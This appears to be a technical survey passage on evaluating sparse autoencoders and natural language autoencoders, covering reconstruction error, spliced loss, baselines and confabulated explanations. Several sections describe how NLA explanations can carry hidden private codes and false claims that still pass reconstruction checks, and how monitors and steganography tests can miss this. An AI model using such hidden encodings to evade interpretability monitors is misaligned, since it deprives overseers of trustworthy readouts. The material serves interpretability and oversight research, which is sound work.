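Very poor reconstruction by a trained SAE means that content is missing. In general, a tool can have a large error just because its output is rotated or has the wrong scale, which loses no information. But SAE training should largely correct such faults, because it fits the latents' directions to minimize the error. Any large error that remains is mostly variation that no weighted sum of the latents can reproduce.

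A sufficiently low error also protects readouts. Deshpande proves that the total distortion over all targets is at most

$$\frac{\left(\|X\|+\|\hat{X}\|\right)^2}{(n\lambda)^2}\,\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2$$

where $\|X\|$ is the most that $X$ can stretch a vector of length 1. If the activations and the penalty stay fixed, driving the error to zero drives the distortion to zero too. The two-planet example is possible only because some error remains, as it does in every practical SAE.

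FVE was also the most consistent of the measures that Korznikov and colleagues tested for significance. Across two models and three layers, it ranked the fully trained SAE significantly above a version of the same design with frozen random parts in all 30 comparisons. A test of how well single latents detect concepts did this in 21 comparisons, and a test of editing the model's answers through SAE latents did it in 20.

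Reconstruction error is most useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations with the same design, width and L0. L0 must also not be so low that mixing features reduces the error, and no single direction should dominate the variance. Under those conditions, a large gap, such as 0.58 against 0.85, is good evidence that the worse SAE has missed something. A gap of a percent or less is weak evidence about the latents, since Delisle and Tan's added penalty made the most important latents far more reproducible while barely changing the error.

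## Cross-entropy after splicing in a reconstruction

Spliced cross-entropy weights an error by how much it worsens the model's predictions, whereas MSE weights errors of the same size equally in every direction of the activation. This makes spliced cross-entropy a better guide to whether a reconstruction has kept what the model uses. But a reconstruction can score almost perfectly and still have lost the one concept a reader cares about, and researchers can improve the score considerably without changing any latents.

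### From reconstruction error to loss

Splicing puts the tool's reconstructions in place of the activations at every position of one layer, and the score is the average rise in next-token loss. For a small reconstruction error, the change in loss on one token is approximately

$$L(\hat{h}) - L(h) \approx g^\top(\hat{h}-h)$$

where the gradient $g$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose an activation encodes both Mars and the length of the current line. The loss rises by 2 nats for each unit of Mars that goes missing, but by only 0.01 nats for each unit of error in the line length. A reconstruction that gets the line length wrong by 2 has a squared error of 4 and raises the loss by 0.02 nats. One that weakens Mars by 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25 but raises the loss by 1 nat. MSE prefers the second reconstruction and spliced cross-entropy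 the first.

MSE and spliced loss often agree. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that MSE closely tracked the rise in loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. TopK SAEs also had a lower spliced loss than other SAEs with the same MSE. In the Qwen3-1.7B SAEs from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on FVE but generally improved the spliced loss.

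The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports a sharper conflict between FVE and spliced loss in two sizes of Pythia. With eight active latents in a middle layer, FVE was 0.81 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.96 for the 410-million-parameter one, yet splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 77% in the larger. The larger model's squared error per token was almost four times as large, but its variance was 18 times as large, so its FVE was higher. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, a pattern that Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations.

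The log is good evidence that FVE was inflated. Its evidence that SAEs preserve less of a larger model's behavior is weak, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlapped and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a separate check with 32 active latents and 100 million training tokens, the loss rose by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

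A rise of 0.3 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers compare it with the damage from removing the activation entirely:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as the ablation scores 0%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses the common version, which ablates by setting the activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the average activation instead. The log on Pythia uses a different formula, $2 - L_{\text{spliced}}/L_{\text{original}}$, which is equivalent to using twice the original loss in place of the ablated loss.

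The choice of baseline can matter more than the reconstruction. If the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3, the same SAE can have any of these scores:

| Baseline | Loss at the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 10.0 | 96% |
| Twice the original loss | 6.0 | 90% |
| Mean ablation | 5.0 | 85% |

Reconstructions score highest when the baseline is zero ablation, which severely damages the model's predictions. In the residual stream, it erases everything earlier layers have passed on and gives later layers an input unlike any in training. Gao and colleagues warn that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behavior very poorly can score high against this baseline.

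For SAEs on the same layer and text, with the same baseline, loss recovered gives the same ranking as the raw rise in loss. Comparisons across layers or papers can misrank SAEs. Suppose a second SAE, at another layer of the same model, has a spliced loss of 3.2, and its developers use a mean-ablation loss of 5.0 as the baseline. It scores 90%, below the first SAE's 96% against zero ablation, even though it raises the model's loss less.

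### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the spliced loss. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but with its reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

The two figures are compatible because large increases in compute buy small reductions in loss. A common approximation is $L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Solving for $C$ gives the equivalent fraction of the original compute:

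$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - E}{L_{\text{spliced}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For example, if $E = 2.0$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 is equivalent to keeping about 17% of the compute, even though loss recovered is 96%. For a stronger model with an original loss of 2.5, the same rise of 0.3 is equivalent to keeping only about 4%. Raw differences in loss therefore understate the damage to better models.

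Researchers without a fitted curve can compare the spliced model with checkpoints from the original model's training. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this for Pythia 160M. Adding one SAE to the residual stream raised the loss to about that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data. The estimate is rough because the checkpoints' loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily over training.

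Converting a loss to compute makes its size easier to judge but can't correct a misranking between two SAEs on the same model, because a higher loss always converts to less compute. A score of 10% also doesn't mean the SAE has captured a tenth of the model's concepts.

### Rare concepts barely change the average

Suppose a concept affects the model's prediction at one token in 10,000, and a reconstruction that drops the concept costs 2 nats there. The average loss rises by

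$$\frac{2}{10{,}000} = 0.0002\ \text{nats}$$

At the affected token, an error of 2 nats is serious. It could lower the probability of the correct word from 0.8 to 0.11. But if the reconstruction is otherwise perfect, its loss recovered is still 99.997% against the zero-ablation baseline in the table above.

Suppose a second reconstruction keeps the concept but raises the loss by 0.001 nats at every token because the model distinguishes slightly less well between commas and periods. Its average rise in loss is five times that of the first, so it ranks lower on spliced cross-entropy. If the rare concept is the model's recognition that it is being tested, an auditor looking for signs of it would learn more from the second reconstruction.

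Training on broad text can produce such omissions. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE with a fixed number of latents uses most of them for frequent, generic patterns. They cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their own SAEs, trained only on medical questions, had an FVE roughly 15–20% higher than general-purpose SAEs for the same models and recovered more of the loss. These SAEs also had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

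Measuring the loss on text where a concept matters reduces the dilution. If the concept affects one token in ten, dropping it raises the average loss by 0.2 nats. But this requires knowing in advance which concept to look for, and it doesn't help with a concept that the model represents but doesn't use in its predictions on that text. A reconstruction can drop such a concept without raising the loss, even if it is what an auditor most needs to know about.

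### Random errors of the same size

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (wesg, 2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations, so both substitutes had equal squared error. Across 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions raised both KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

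Shortening an activation without changing its direction had almost no effect on the predictions, so the gap is not explained by SAE reconstructions tending to be shorter than the original activations. Errors reinforcing one another across positions don't explain it either, because the SAE's reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random point when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. Some reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random point, while others did far more. The gap was smaller in SAEs on attention outputs, with a ratio of 0.9 to 1.7.

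Gurnee suggested that the random points might be an unfair baseline. If activations occupy only half of the available dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest, about half of a random error's squared length falls in dimensions where it does no harm. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with more realistic random errors. They took each error's direction from the difference between two activations, which were either artificial ones with the same covariance as real activations or real ones from other texts.

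Both kinds of error changed the predictions much more than Gurnee's random points did, and their effect was close to that of SAE errors. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably across layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a step toward another real activation than to a step in a random direction. Part of that sensitivity may instead arise because a step toward another activation also removes some of the original one, which Lee and Heimersheim found especially disruptive.

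The later work largely removes the reason to call SAE errors pathological, but the disagreement between the two scores remains. Two substitutes with identical squared error can differ severalfold in their effect on the model, and an SAE's errors tend to fall in directions the model uses. Those errors also have structure. In *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, which suggests the SAEs had left out learnable content. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones.

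Gurnee also recommended KL divergence over cross-entropy, because the loss misses any change that leaves the correct token's probability the same.

### Training autoencoders on the model's output

If spliced loss is the better score, it makes sense to train on it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) trained SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions, plus the usual sparsity penalty. For a given L0, these end-to-end SAEs raised GPT-2 small's loss by less than 45% as much as SAEs trained on MSE.

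Despite the low loss, activations in the layers after the splice were much further from the originals than with ordinary SAEs, and two training runs produced quite different latents. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same output through different computations. In the planet prompt, an SAE could replace "Mars" with content that leads straight to "red". The spliced model would answer correctly, with a KL divergence near zero, but someone reading the latents would be misled about how the original model reached its answer.

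To discourage such shortcuts, Braun and colleagues added the reconstruction error at every later layer up to the last to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \lambda\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{h}_k-h_k\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ after the splice, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. Three SAEs at layer 6 with similar spliced losses show how the methods compare:

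| Trained on | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The added term made the latents consistent between training runs and brought the later activations much closer to the originals. Automated interpretability scores were no worse than those of ordinary SAEs at a similar L0.

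Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They replied that explanations are better when they account for more of the model's performance, so researchers should optimize for this directly. Later results weaken this reply. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) compared SAEs trained on KL and MSE throughout with SAEs that switched to this combination only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. The two kinds had similar spliced losses, but the fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including one that measures whether editing latents can change a single fact about a city without changing others.

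Karvonen offers two explanations that would be less damaging to end-to-end training. The model's real concepts may be more tangled than the benchmarks reward, in which case the end-to-end SAEs could be more faithful despite their scores. Alternatively, correlations within each batch may have harmed the latents, because end-to-end training has to process tokens in their original order. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end latents to affect GPT-2's output more strongly than ordinary ones but found no such advantage, which doesn't favor the first explanation.

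The brief final stage of training reduced the rise in loss by 20–50%, with mixed effects on SAEBench. Karvonen also left a trained SAE unchanged and passed its output through a small additional network. One version was just a linear correction,

$$\hat{h}' = \hat{h} + UV\hat{h}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices trained on the new objective. This achieved roughly 60% of the improvement from retraining the SAE itself. The same latents were active on the same texts, at the same strengths and with the same descriptions, so someone reading them would have learned nothing more. As when tool B multiplied its outputs by 0.4, the score improved because of a correction to the output. A lower spliced loss is therefore weak evidence of more informative latents unless both SAEs have had the same chance to make such corrections.

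### Splicing in values predicted from descriptions

People who use an SAE usually read descriptions of its latents, but ordinary splicing doesn't use them. Changing a latent's description from "planets" to "recipes" would not change the spliced loss.

Paulo and Belrose removed the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the latent strengths from the activation. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, received the preceding text and the description of one latent, and predicted how active that latent should be on the last token. With $d_i$ for the description of latent $i$ and $s$ for the predictor,

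$$\tilde{z}_i = s(d_i, \text{text}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D\tilde{z} + b_D$$

The predictor isn't given the activation, so a vague or false description leads it to predict the wrong strengths, which usually raises the loss. The test therefore scores the descriptions, although the score also depends on how well the predictor uses them.

The main experiment replaced one MLP in Pythia 160M with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. Llama predicted how active each latent would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each of 10,000 prompts. Its ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often and how strongly each latent fires. They then kept the 32 largest values and spliced the resulting reconstruction into the model.

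The loss was about the same as with the MLP's output set to zero, and equivalent to that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. Paulo and Belrose later described the outcome as "mostly negative" in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025).

They attribute the failure mainly to false positives. Even if the predictor ruled out 99% of inactive latents, it would mark more than 300 as active, ten times the true number. In practice it ruled out only about 80%, leaving about 6,500 false positives per token. Rescaling removed most of these but also many correct predictions.

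Scoring no better than zeros doesn't show that the descriptions are useless to a reader. Predicting that every latent is always inactive would convey no information, like tool A's constant output, yet its loss would be only slightly higher. Descriptions that did well on a separate test of recognizing a latent's active texts also led to fewer false positives and misses here, so they contained some information about the latents. The rescaling may also have hidden part of that information. It gave the predictions a realistic distribution, but the earlier examples suggest that shrinking uncertain predictions toward their average would have reduced the error further.

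The negative result does show that the descriptions were not specific enough to replace the latents. An SAE whose encoder produces an excellent spliced loss can have descriptions that predict its latents poorly, and a reader who relies on those descriptions learns much less than they would expect from the loss. The latents may still be understandable in other ways. Paulo and Belrose question whether the meaning of a meaningful latent must fit in a short sentence.

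## Text explanations scored by how well they rebuild activations

A false description of an SAE latent leaves the spliced loss unchanged because the reconstruction doesn't use the description. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the text is the only link between the original activation and its reconstruction, so wrong words can lower the score. NLA explanations become more useful in most respects as FVE rises. But the model that rebuilds the activation learns its own mapping from text to activations, and an NLA whose claims were almost all false scored nearly as well as an ordinary one.

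### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the verbalizer from all the layers of the model under study. It writes a text $z$ about the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, about two thirds of the way through the Claude models. It reads $z$ and applies a learned affine map to its own activation at the last token to produce the reconstruction $R(z)$.

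An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, ending with a description of the last token. Claude never sees the activation, so these summaries are guesses from the text alone. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. FVE typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 at this stage.

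Reinforcement learning follows, with the negative squared error as the basic reward:

$$r(h,z) = -\|h-R(z)\|_2^2$$

For the NLAs on open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor trains on them. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the explanations with above-average rewards. A KL penalty keeps its word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start, which helps keep the text readable. Neither the reward nor the penalty measures whether claims match the source text. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the log of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

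*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. It also warns that explanations can be wrong and recommends reading them for themes instead of relying on single claims.

### Explanations become more useful as FVE rises

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and tested successive checkpoints on five kinds of question with known answers. In one test, a grader uses the explanation to classify the source text. In another, the source text is about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a symbol always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation should reveal which. Scores on all five tests rose with FVE in every training run, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86%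 on classification.

These comparisons are good evidence for FVE because each one uses a single target model. They don't show that an explanation adds anything to the transcript, since a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. Agents with NLAs outperformed agents without them on an auditing benchmark, which is more relevant to that question.

A deletion test also supports FVE. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into claims and checked each against the source text. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The reward therefore favors true claims to some extent, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims in a single explanation were false.

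Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They paired similar texts that differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model answered a question about one text using either that text's explanation or the other's. The score is the log ratio of the probabilities that the judge gave the correct answer in the two cases, so explanations that mention only a loan score zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

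Most of this rise occurred because the wrong explanation misled the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats. Log loss alone causes some of this imbalance, because raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 80% gains 0.47 nats, while lowering it to 20% loses 0.92. Either way, the explanations gained detail specific to their source.

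### Higher FVE with less useful or less accurate text

The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This is weak evidence of misranking because the target models differ. Opus 4.6's activations may be harder to rebuild, and a verbalizer made from a more capable model may write better descriptions. As with the medical image embeddings, the result is mainly a reason not to compare FVE between models.

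Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a clearer conflict within training runs. They trained four versions of an NLA on Qwen3-8B from three random seeds each, for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. Averaged over the 12 runs, every test score improved in the first 100 iterations. After that, two scores fell even though the reconstruction reward kept improving:

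- **Math methods.** Qwen answers a problem at once with only a number, so any working is internal. A judge checks whether an explanation of the activation just before the answer mentions a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula.
- **Historical period.** A judge uses explanations to assign a prose excerpt from 1700–1920 to one of three eras.

On these two questions, the reconstruction loss misranks the early and late checkpoints. In the second test, the explanations were informative at least to a reader like Qwen3-8B, which was more accurate with them than with the excerpts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the excerpts alone.

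Other abilities kept improving for most of training, including revealing a secret word that a model was trained to hide. So neither checkpoint is better for every question. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces details that matter little for reconstruction, such as a text's era, with details that matter more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality fall steadily during training, and the early runs that degenerated into garbled text had no warm start. Their training recipe applies a logarithm to the reward. In informal experiments, removing this step made the writing noticeably better and more coherent at the same FVE, so FVE does not capture these differences in quality.

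The rate of false claims stayed high and roughly flat during the Claude runs, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose in the three open models. By the end of training, 78–84% of the claims they could check against the source text were unsupported or contradicted. They combined the share of such claims with the number of writing defects into an index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78 in Qwen, 0.96 in Gemma and 0.90 in Apertus. A rising FVE is therefore no sign that the claims are becoming more accurate. The correlation does not prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since both quantities tend to increase over a training run.

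An explanation with many false claims can still be informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor uses an explanation to pick the right account from a set of alternatives. The monitor can still succeed despite the false claims if the true ones distinguish the right account from the others. But a reader without such a set of alternatives has to decide which claims to believe.

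### An NLA that started from false descriptions

In a robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers used Anthropic's published code and varied the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start. They trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. With ordinary summaries, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's own version.

In the mildest variation, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. In the next variation, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. The researchers attribute this to the verbalizer's limit of 150 tokens, since words that don't vary with the activation take up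 space without helping the reconstructor.

For the main experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to each snippet. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, one statement placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. But Claude almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly. After supervised training, the reconstructor achieved an FVE of 0.33 from these false descriptions, compared with 0.61 for a reconstructor trained on ordinary ones.

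Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of this gap. Claude Opus 4.8 then split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored whether each was true of its source text, with partial credit. The researchers call true claims "plausible".

| Warm-start descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
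| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the higher FVE also made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other, but their FVEs differed by only 0.02. Within the ordinary run, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds as reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than both of these NLAs, yet 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. That comparison is only suggestive because it involves different models and judges.

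The study used one small, older model and a small training set. Its measure of plausibility is also limited because a statement that is false of the text could in principle describe something the model computed, though this seems unlikely for the statements about Portuguese fishing villages.

### Why false text can rebuild an activation

The researchers proposed two causes. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an experimenter studied the text that the Gemma-3-12B NLA produced for 40,000 tokens. Almost all of the explanations the experimenter read had three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the context with a comment, and a description of the last token. Removing the last part increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the first two together. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin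 and Chanin, 2026) describes the same format, which probably comes from the warm-start instructions.

The robustness study supports this explanation. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70. The false descriptions usually had the last word right, and that word matters most for the score, but a reader who has the prompt can already see it.

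Quoting more of the prompt can also produce a high score. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that receives 12 consecutive activations, and its explanations copied runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. In a quick follow-up to the robustness study, an NLA trained to quote the last 64 tokens ended at 0.67, the same as a new baseline, although most of the quotation was made up.

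The second proposed cause is that the false claims vary predictably with the text. If a verbalizer tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and royal decrees for texts about history, a reconstructor can learn to recover the topic from the invention. The invented claims then carry information about the activation, even though they are false when read in the ordinary way.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found evidence for each cause in a different setting. In the first, Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related control, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.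 The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended more on the general subject than on specific facts.

The second setting used synthetic stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of these false claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false wording therefore worked as a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it. One code used a fact that the target model had not yet processed, so the activation could not have contained it.

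### A code is different from an average

Suppose a verbalizer writes "Jupiter" whenever the activation contains Mars and "Mars" whenever it contains Jupiter. A reconstructor trained on this text learns to switch them back and can rebuild both activations perfectly. More generally, let $s$ be any one-to-one replacement of one text by another. If the verbalizer writes $s(z)$ instead of $z$, a reconstructor $R'$ that first reverses the replacement gives

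$$R'(s(z)) = R(s^{-1}(s(z))) = R(z)$$

The error is exactly the same, but a person who reads the text in the ordinary way is wrong about the planet every time.

With the switched planets, squared error gives true and false text the same score, because the reconstructor need not give words their usual meanings. This failure is different from averaging, where squared error scored tool A's constant zero better than tool B's guesses. The two texts are equally informative in Blackwell's sense, since someone who knew the code could recover everything, but people reading an NLA explanation don't know the code.

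Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, but that the text can still misdescribe what the activation does. They compare this to a model's written reasoning, which people may take as a report of the process that produced an answer even though training only made the two go together.

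*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes an independently developed NLA whose explanations can identify an activation without accurately describing its source text. In one example, the source is about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the explanation describes Sarah giving away marbles. Across 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, the reconstruction from the explanation was closest to its own original 95.7% of the time. Yet a judge using the explanations to identify the source's language was right only 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. A linear classifier on the same activations reached 99.5%. Training on multilingual text raised the judge's accuracy to 78.5%, so better training data could correct much of this omission.

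### Checks for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography, which is information hidden in text beyond its apparent meaning. They altered explanations in ways that should preserve the meaning and measured FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing, and translating into French each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow during training. These results make it unlikely that the NLAs relied heavily on the order of points or exact English wording.

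Paraphrasing or translating the explanations doesn't rule out the kind of code that Dingeto found. A paraphrase of a false claim is still false, and translating "Jupiter" into French doesn't show whether the reconstructor treats it as Mars. A separately trained reconstructor is a better check because it had no chance to learn the first pair's conventions. Dingeto also trained one on different sentence patterns that shared only the words for the facts, and got nearly the same results.

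Rewriting an explanation to make it coherent also lowered FVE substantially, as did summarizing it in two or three sentences. The drop may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of hidden codes, because both alterations remove content. In particular, the coherent rewrites remove contradictory claims, though it is unclear why contradictions would help.

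### Contradictory claims as a possible average

One interpretation, which none of these studies tests directly, is that a set of contradictory claims acts as an average in words. Suppose the verbalizer can tell only that an activation contains Mars or Jupiter, with equal probability, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If it writes "Mars" and the reconstructor outputs the Mars direction, the squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. If it names both planets, the reconstructor can output the direction halfway between them, rescaled to length 1. The error is then always

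$$2 - 2 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.59$$

A reconstructor could learn to give less weight to a lone "Mars", but it could not infer from that word whether the alternative was Jupiter or Saturn. Naming both Mars and Jupiter would therefore still improve the reconstruction, even in two contradictory sentences.

In an example from the paper by Lek and colleagues, the source gives the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation offers three different names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are false, but each surname contains "ell", and together they may indicate a real name of roughly that form better than any one of them would. The drop in FVE after coherent rewrites also fits this interpretation.

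There are other possible causes. The verbalizer picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, which can produce contradictions that serve no purpose, and the rewrites may have removed more than contradictions. A direct test would be to join the same candidates with "or" and check whether FVE stays the same. Even if the interpretation is right, the text differs usefully from a numerical average because a reader can see the separate candidates and what they have in common.

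### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward's dependence on an average. Both the activation and its reconstruction have length 1. With $\mu_z = \mathbb{E}[h\mid z]$ for the conditional mean given the text, the lowest expected error is

$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-u\|^2\mid z\right] = 2-2\|\mu_z\|$$

Expanding the square gives $2-2u^\top\mu_z$, which is smallest when $u$ points along $\mu_z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows this to left or right conveys one bit, but those two directions average to zero, so $\mu_z$ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no text.

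Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a text that rules out up and down helps the reconstructor recover the original. Over many noise levels, this text scores about $\ln 2$ nats in the four-direction example, which is the one bit it conveys.

The table compares the usual reward with Flow-NLA. False claims include those that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

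| Model | False claims, usual reward | False claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, usual reward | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims with little change in classification accuracy, and its text had fewer writing defects. Most of its claims were still false, because the new reward doesn't check them against the source either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

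When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims directly throughout training, the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the penalty mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Leaving out the university's name avoids the penalty for naming the wrong one, much as leaving out a planet avoids the double penalty under squared error.

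The researchers had more success when they used a judge only for a final 50 iterations, to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Claims about the source text became substantially more accurate, while a vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

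## Judgments by people and by language models

Depending on what the researchers ask, a study of readers can reveal false words that an NLA's reconstruction score does not penalize, and specific words that are informative even though they barely change the loss.

### Preference and prediction

Some studies ask people which output they prefer or how convincing they find it. Others ask people to use the output to predict the network's behavior, such as its response to a new input, and then check the predictions against what the network does. Papers often call this task forward simulation.

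Only prediction measures information, because its score depends on what the network does. Suppose three tools each output one definite word, either Mars or Jupiter, and name each planet equally often. The first names the planet the network identified 70% of the time, like tool B. The second does so 58% of the time, like the random draw, and the third 50% of the time, because it tosses a coin. Raters who see only the words would give all three tools the same average rating, even though readers who relied on the first would be right most often. Raters who also see the prompt can reject irrelevant outputs, but they could still give a high rating to a tool that ignored the activation and made a plausible guess from the prompt.

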